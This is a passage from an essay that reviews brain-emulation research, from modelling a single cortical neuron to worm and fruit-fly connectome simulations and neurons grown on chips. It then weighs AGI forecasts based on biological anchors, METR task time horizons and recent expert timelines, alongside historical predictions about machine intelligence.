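| Molecules | Receptors, hormones and the cell's upkeep of itself | Jaeger is right that a neuron is much more than a switch, but a program can still reproduce it |
| Quantum states | Superposition or entanglement across many molecules | The brain uses quantum effects, and a quantum computer may be the practical way to copy it |

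Penrose's theory predicts that no program would work at any of these levels, at least for human understanding.

A successful copy of a brain would be easier to interpret than a failed one. If a copy without quantum states behaves like the original animal, that animal's behaviour doesn't need them. If the copy fails, the cause could be the missing quantum states, a badly measured synapse or a software bug. A copy of an adult brain would also inherit the results of evolution and a childhood, so it couldn't show that a mind can arise without either.

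### Imitating one neuron

The units in artificial neural networks are loosely based on neurons but are far simpler. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) studied how large a network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a rat's pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. The model divides the dendrites into many small compartments, each with up to 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed the model random input through its synapses, recorded its output every millisecond, and trained networks to predict that output from the same input.

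A network with seven layers of 128 units each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage and predicted the spikes with high accuracy. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which pass more or less current depending on the voltage around them, so that neighbouring synapses affect one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents, a single layer of 128 units was enough. They needed only one unit to reproduce the simplest standard model of a neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

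*In the Spotlight*, from Beniaguev and colleagues' own institute, ELSC, says that imitating one cortical neuron takes 600 to 900 artificial ones. The researchers call their network's complexity an upper bound, because a smaller network might do as well if someone found the right weights. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance was already close to its best with four layers. The number of layers needed also depends on the standard of accuracy. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, but an average rate leaves out the exact timing of each spike.

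So estimates of the brain's computing power based on counting neurons may be hundreds of times too low. But the trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, which suggests much of the biological detail can be compressed without changing what the cell does. How much of this complexity the brain uses is unknown, because the inputs were random.

The experiment can't test the quantum claim because the detailed model is a set of classical equations. Beniaguev and colleagues showed that one program can imitate another. If living neurons do something that the equations leave out, the network would leave it out too.

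### A worm with 300 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with roughly 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published the first map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of its nervous system.

The map of the worm's nervous system shows which neurons touch and where they form synapses. It doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, because that depends on molecules that an electron microscope mostly can't distinguish. It also misses chemical signals that travel outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can change the behaviour of distant neurons for seconds or hours. Researchers make the map from dead tissue, so it also can't show plasticity, the way connections change as the animal learns.

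Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in living worms and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring, partly because of chemicals released outside the synapses. But up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Since such worms behave much alike, ordinary worm behaviour probably doesn't depend on every connection.

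OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls but doesn't yet reproduce the animal's full range of behaviour. In 2024 a Chinese group released BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of 136 neurons to a simulated body that zigzags towards food. The group could check its cell models against electrical recordings from only five representative neurons, and it adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Many synapse settings might produce similar activity, so the zigzag doesn't show that the model moves by the same mechanism as the worm.

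A group led by Quilee Simeon ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best network could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the rate of improvement that predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Failures to simulate the worm are better evidence that nobody has collected the necessary data than that brains can't be copied, as is sometimes argued. Researchers have never recorded even 90% of a worm's neurons at once, and no existing simulation includes the neuropeptides. Until someone fills those gaps, we can't tell from these failures whether the missing ingredient is quantum, chemical or just a quantity nobody has measured.

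### Two models of the fruit fly

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons, yet models built from its wiring have done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues modelled about 127,400 neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

1. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, starts at −52 millivolts and stays silent until it receives input.
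2. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The type of neurotransmitter determines the direction.
3. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and goes back to −52.
4. The researchers switch on chosen sensory neurons and see which others start to fire.

They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the signal reached a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths.

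Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 of them did. Another 4 did so among the 95 types that the model had predicted would not. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, although always predicting "no" would have been correct for 87%. Over all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this screen. Researchers had thought that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

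The model was wrong about neurons that work by silencing others, because its own neurons are silent to begin with. It was also wrong about a cell called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides. Ordinary omissions can therefore explain the known failures without quantum states or anything that a program couldn't include. But extending the mouthparts is close to a reflex, and the model can't learn.

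*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate some of what the map leaves out. The researchers modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the wiring from the map, but 734 parameters, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, were unknown. They set these by training the network with gradient descent to judge motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

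The researchers trained 50 such networks and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Taken together, these networks correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also identified the cells that respond to movement in a particular direction. Both the detailed wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers got the directions wrong, and training didn't fix the problem in networks with only a coarse map of which cell types connect. Even in the best group of models, one important cell type, Tm4, responded to light in the wrong way.

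This method is partly copying a brain and partly training a network, since gradient descent supplied values that were missing from the map. It works best when the map rules out most alternatives and the researchers know what the circuit is for, but nobody could describe the purpose of a whole human cortex as briefly.

### Virtual flies and the price of a mouse

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a virtual body. In the company's video, a simulated fly walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The brain is based on Shiu and colleagues' model. The new part is the link between brain and body, which Eon hadn't released, according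 to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the link to the body.

The same question applies to the virtual flies that spread online in September, after Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries commands to the body. The map covers about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*) and more than 300 million connections (IBTimes Australia, *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days, people had flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked at the code where he could find it. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song and made little use of what it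 saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring produced most of the behavior. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting from sensation to movement through an intact wiring diagram is still a research problem.

But mapping is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, nearly all of it for people to correct the computer's tracing, and could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the emulation report, now suggests about five years and $100 million. The savings would come from swelling the tissue so that its connections are visible under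 ordinary microscopes, labelling each neuron with its own colours, and using AI to check the tracing.

That is less than $1.50 per neuron, about a seventieth of the zebrafish price. It depends on combining methods that researchers have mostly demonstrated separately. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost roughly $120 billion.

Running the copy may be easier than making it. Simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which a single advanced chip can perform, and one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Checking the copy is harder because, although researchers can take as long as they need to slice a dead brain, they can record only about 1% of a living mouse's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn the rules by which structure determines function in worms, flies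 and fish, then apply them to mammals.

### Growing neurons on chips

Some researchers use living cells instead of reproducing the brain's physics in a machine. If Jaeger is right that AGI could come only from a biological laboratory, it would likely begin with work like this.

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, mostly at the Australian company Cortical Labs, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that neurons in a dish had learned to play Pong. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse cells on an array of electrodes. *Playing Brains* describes how signals to one region indicated the ball's position, while activity in another region moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and irregular stimulation when it missed. Kagan and colleagues relied on a theory that living systems act to make their inputs more predictable, which implied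 that the cells would learn to hit the ball. Play improved within five minutes, but not in the control conditions.

The paper's title drew most of the criticism. Fuat Balcı and colleagues replied in 2023 that the experiment showed neither sentience nor intelligence. Kagan's group had defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. This definition leaves out feeling and seems to cover a lot of software. The evidence that the cultures learned in some way is stronger than the evidence that they were sentient, but they still often missed the ball.

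Cortical Labs now sells a device called the CL1, which TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes as the company's first commercial system. The company says its neurons need minimal energy and training data "to master complex tasks". Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) report the company's best published test of this claim in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study with the Honda Research Institute.

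The task was to find food on a six-by-six grid. At each step, a culture received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind. The most active of three regions of the culture determined whether it went forward, turned left or turned right. The researchers tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signals, using 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of play, and found 12 that consistently worked. With these, the cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as much as a replay of neurons' spontaneous activity. Dishes without cells showed almost no improvement, so the neurons were adapting.

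The cultures also scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as much as a deep Q-network, a program that uses a neural network to learn which moves lead to reward. But both had only 150 steps to learn, and deep Q-networks usually need many thousands. A three-line program could do the task without any learning, by turning towards the smell and otherwise going forward. A simple learning program would need only a table of nine numbers, one for each combination of signal and move. Zhou and colleagues left out both kinds of program because they considered them too simple to capture complex learning. That makes sense for studying how neurons learn, but it means the result doesn't show that neurons learn more efficiently than software in general.

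Later demonstrations are less impressive than they look. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* says that about 200,000 cells "mastered" Doom this year, but gives no scores, and programs were already learning Doom from the screen image in 2016. In October, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) described how researchers at Bristol fed touch signals from Braille letters into brain organoids and identified the letters 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three. The organoids transformed the signals and a conventional program learned to tell the results apart, so the tissue itself hadn't learned to read. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports another project, in which Cortical Labs used cultured neurons to control a walking robot.

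These cultures are tiny, so their weakness isn't strong evidence against the biological view. Still, a bumblebee has about as many neurons as the Pong culture, and it can learn a two-step puzzle by watching another bee. Being alive and made of neurons is therefore not enough for that kind of learning. The bee also has a body and a brain whose organisation evolved, which fits the developmental view better than the view that intelligence comes from living matter itself. Cultures also have the drawback of Hinton's mortal computation, because nobody can copy what one dish has learned into another.

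### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

An AGI doesn't have to copy a brain, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to flap its wings. The seven-layer network therefore helps to estimate how much computation a brain emulation would need, but it is much less useful for estimating how much an AGI would need.

The comparison with aeroplanes holds only if we can describe what a mind does without mentioning living cells, as engineers can describe flight without mentioning feathers or muscle.

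A computer can simulate some functions without performing them. A simulated stomach digests no food, because digestion is a physical change in the food. But a simulated mathematician can produce a real proof, because a proof is the same whether neurons or chips found it. Flexible problem solving is mostly like proving a theorem. Physical tasks such as mending a leaking ceiling also take hands and eyes, but a robot can have those. Consciousness may be more like digestion, as Searle thought.

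Jaeger's idea of judgment is a harder case, because he explains it in terms of what matters to an organism that has to keep itself alive. But if judgment helps an agent notice and solve problems, testers can measure its effect without looking at what the agent is made of. If it makes no difference to anything the agent does, a machine could lack it and still be an AGI.

### What would embarrass each side

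An emulated mouse would be the strongest challenge to the quantum view. Suppose researchers scanned a trained mouse, built a copy with ordinary electrical and chemical processes but no long-lived quantum states, and found that it remembered its old maze and learned a new one at the normal speed. Hameroff and Penrose could hardly object that a mouse's brain is too small, since it has far more than the 20,000 neurons their original figures require for a conscious moment. They could still say that mice find their way on "auto-pilot". Answering that objection would require a copy of a mathematician that kept proving new theorems.

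The same mouse could also provide evidence against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument. Experimenters would give the copy and living mice unfamiliar objects in situations where the objects could be useful. If the copy discovered as many uses as the living mice, a program would have found new affordances without having to keep itself alive.

Experiments on the worm could produce the most awkward result for people who think a program can do everything a brain does. The worm has so few neurons that researchers might one day measure its connections, receptors, neuropeptides and rules of plasticity, all in the same animals. If emulations that included all this detail kept making the same errors, and neither chance nor measurement error could explain them, the program's physics would be missing something that happens in the worm. Swapping isotopes could then help show whether it was a quantum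 effect. Such a result wouldn't prevent a machine from matching human abilities by other means, but it would be the first good evidence that a nervous system does something programs can't.

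## What each view implies for when general AI arrives

Each view about what a mind needs also implies something about when AGI could arrive, though often less than its supporters suppose.

If Penrose is right that some human problem solving is uncomputable, an ordinary computer will never have human understanding, however fast it is and however long anyone trains it. He leaves room for other machines, but nobody can calculate a date for them yet, because engineers would first need an equation for the uncomputable step in his theory and then hardware that uses it. Quantum physics without that premise, as in Fisher's theory of nuclear spins, would at most delay AGI until better quantum computers exist.

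Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument also implies that no program will ever be an AGI. Jaeger expects that AGI, if it comes at all, will come from a biological laboratory, but he doesn't say when. The argument depends on the premise that only something that keeps itself alive can work out what is relevant. Without that premise, life might still be necessary for consciousness, but the arrival of AGI wouldn't depend on living machines.

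The developmental view can yield a specific date. A machine that began a twenty-year upbringing in 2027 would finish in 2047. The wait could be much longer if the first design failed, since five attempts in a row would take a century. But a machine that gained experience a hundred times faster than a child would get through twenty years in about ten weeks, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether anyone can speed up the way a machine gains experience.

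People who hope to design a mind from a specification have to wait until someone understands how intelligence works, and there is no trend from which to predict when that will happen. The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc were no guide to how many more it would need. On the training view, AGI arrives when developers train a suitable network at a large enough scale, so forecasting its arrival requires an estimate of that scale.

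Even if nobody could write a mind by hand, we can't infer from this how long building one would take. At Turing's rate of a thousand binary digits a day, one programmer would need about three million years to write out a language model with 70 billion weights, but training sets all the weights within months.

### Forecasts anchored in biology

Brains are the only undisputed examples of general intelligence, so some forecasters use them to estimate how much computing a machine would need. The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which Cotra associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI, starting from four quantities in nature.

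- **A human lifetime.** If a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it performs 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 32 years. Neural networks learn from much more data than people do, so Cotra thought the requirement would more likely be about a thousand times higher.
- **The brain's size.** She assumed a neural network that performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, ten times as many as a brain, and used trends in existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. The answer was between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> operations.
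- **The genome.** Training might have to set only as many numbers as there are bytes in human DNA, about 750 million, but each example would have to last for years.
- **Evolution.** The first neurons appeared roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ago. Cotra treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm, with 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second and 10<sup>21</sup> individuals alive at any time. That comes to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>41</sup> in total.

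The range for the brain-sized network is so wide because of what Cotra calls the horizon length, roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Her formula is

training operations = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>

Here F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of weights. KP<sup>α</sup> is the number of examples the model needs, with K and α estimated from existing networks. The horizon is about a second for guessing the next word, but may be a year for a business decision. Lengthening it from a second to a day multiplies the training computation by 86,400. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples. It also performs about ten times as many operations per second, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation.

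Cotra gave the lifetime estimate only a 5% probability, because if transformative AI were so cheap, some company would probably have trained it already. She gave the brain-sized network 65%, split between short, medium and long horizons, and the genome and evolution estimates 10% each, leaving 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. She doubted the genome estimate partly because it implied that about $2 million would buy a program able to learn a new video game within minutes, and nobody had made one.

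Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years later Cotra moved her median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and got 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox then put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which brought the date forward to 2030.

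Most of the difference came from Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, a figure she drew mainly from a single study of image recognition and then adjusted downwards. Efficiency tripled each year instead. Combined with a 3.6-fold annual increase in the computing used in the largest training runs, that gives growth of about 10.7 times a year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

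### Does evolution's cost limit the engineer's?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that engineers and natural selection use resources so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also expected someone to find a way to build AGI with less computation long before anyone could afford the amounts in Cotra's larger estimates. An earlier forecast illustrates the risk of relying on such estimates. In 1988 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it earlier, but human-level AI did not follow.

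Cotra's defenders answer that the anchors are better for setting a limit than for picking a date. If evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computing, then people with the same amount have at least one method that worked, and a method that needs less computing would only bring the date forward. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky said. His objection is a good reason not to treat 2052 as the most likely date, but it doesn't show that evolution's total is too low.

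Evolution's total may be too low for other reasons. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that animals evolved in a world that already existed, whereas a programmer would have to simulate the world as well as the brains. Evolution on Earth may also have produced intelligence by luck, in which case repeating it once might not be enough. On the other hand, evolution was very wasteful. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used less computing in all its training than evolution used in a single second.

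Progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, without the change of method Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten still concludes that he was right to expect AGI before 2050, because either deep learning would work sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find something better.

### How far training runs are from evolution's total

In 2020 the largest training run took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Most leading developers no longer publish these figures, but growth of 3.6 times a year for six years would give about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2026. Evolution's total is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> times larger. At the same growth rate, closing the gap would take log(5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ÷ log(3.6), or about 26 years, until 2052. If today's largest run is ten times bigger than this estimate, the date would be about two years earlier.

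The table shows when each trend would reach Cotra's totals. Those totals are based on the algorithms of 2020, so better algorithms should make the dates earlier.

| Cotra's estimate | Operations | Her probability | Growth in computing only (3.6 times a year) | With better algorithms (10.7 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime × 1,000 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5% | 2027 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
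| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates should not be taken literally. Advanced chips perform very roughly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so 10<sup>41</sup> operations would take more than a hundred million times humanity's annual energy use. Even the 2037 date requires about a million times as much computing as today's largest runs. Anyone who thinks a machine must repeat all of evolution should therefore expect a very long wait. The upper rows are more relevant for someone who thinks good algorithms and human text can replace most of that process.

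### Measuring what models can do

Another way to forecast AGI is to ignore biology and track what models can do. The most influential measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

1. People with relevant skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record how long each one takes them.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
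3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people need.
4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings, or one every four months since March 2025. If the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in autumn 2028.

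The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of a 12-hour horizon that could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Better data will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and probably cost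 more than a million dollars.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for forecasting AGI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses limitations that METR itself had listed: a program scores the results, the model never has to work with or against anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that software is only one kind of work and that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

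METR's November study also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are the best current support for Jaeger's emphasis on judgment, though they show only what present models do badly.

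Data from inside AI companies suggest a shorter horizon than the 27-hour figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's research work is therefore probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Much of that gap may arise because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, and specialists who know the project can be up to ten times faster.

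The gap is larger when agents must be more reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's measure would give estimates 33 and 41 times longer. He concludes that forecasters have mistaken progress on tidy problems for progress on real work. This is a strong objection to taking the 27 hours literally, but agents have still been improving, as their success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

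### What forecasters expect now

The most prominent short-timeline forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Such an AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything, so it would more than meet the definition of AGI for intellectual work.

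Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts mainly because of another METR study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The researchers' range was 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues had used their model to estimate a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

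Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration could end when funding runs short. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the default.

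Sceptics tend not to give dates. Marcus doubts that the METR graph shows much progress towards general intelligence, and Naam thinks the real trend is much slower than the forecasts, but neither gives a year for AGI in these arguments. Landgrebe and Smith say AGI will never run on a computer. The two sides are hard to compare because a forecast of "not soon" may never be clearly wrong, while one of 2027 can be checked in about a year.

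Short-term forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher called a January forecast of about 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year much too cautious. The November figure of 27 hours suggests the forecast was quite good, though it was measured on different tasks.

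### Predictions that machines never would

In 1950 Turing collected predictions of this kind, including that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. He thought the people who made them were generalising from the limited machines they had seen. He also discussed a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Programs now write sonnets, but nobody can test Jefferson's condition by reading them, because the text of a poem doesn't establish why it was written.

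More recent claims vary in the same way.

| Claim | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat: word statistics can't settle what "they" refers to | Sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators | Language models passed |
| Zador: scaling up networks is unlikely to match a child's language and reasoning | Comparison with a four-year-old | Language models passed on written tasks |
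| Landgrebe and Smith: machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training | New, hidden and constantly renewed material | GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, which fits most of the description |
| Feferman: machines lack the understanding that finds proofs | None named, but famous open problems are a natural choice | Claude's 2026 proofs count against it |
| Roli and colleagues: programs can't find new uses for things | None named, but improvised repairs would be a good one | No decisive trial yet |
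| van Rooij and colleagues: AI will be a "decoy" for decades | Performance should stop improving as situations get more complex, but they name no level | Too vague to have failed |
| Lucas and Penrose: minds exceed every program | None, because a program can reproduce any finite list of theorems | Untestable by results |

The claims that machines would never pass a clear test have done badly. That is partly because a single success refutes such a claim, but even after many failures, a later machine might still succeed. A fairer comparison would include predictions about particular methods, some of which held up well, such as Dreyfus's prediction about hand-written rules.

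### Predictions that machines soon would

Optimists have been wrong at least as often, usually about dates. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 29 years too early. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Minsky's forecast of AI within a generation failed too, as did Lenat's timetable for Cyc.

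Turing did better, but he was also too early. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which each questioner talked to a person and a program at the same time. In 2025 they reported that questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a particular persona. This result came about 25 years after Turing's date, and the program needed far more storage than the 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits he had allowed.

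Many of these forecasters extrapolated from programs that worked only in narrow settings, and Moravec extrapolated from hardware before anyone had suitable software. Today's forecasts that general AI will arrive soon have a better basis, because they extend a measured trend in systems that already do a wide range of useful work. They still depend on progress on tasks whose results can be checked carrying over to the rest of human work.

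Forecasts have recently been wrong in both directions. Cotra's 2020 forecast now looks too late, and Tao's suggestion of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was wrong within about a month. But according to Naam, the fast scenario in *AI 2027* predicted that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, whereas METR measured 27 hours. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless calculate that AI is speeding up its own development five months ahead of that scenario.
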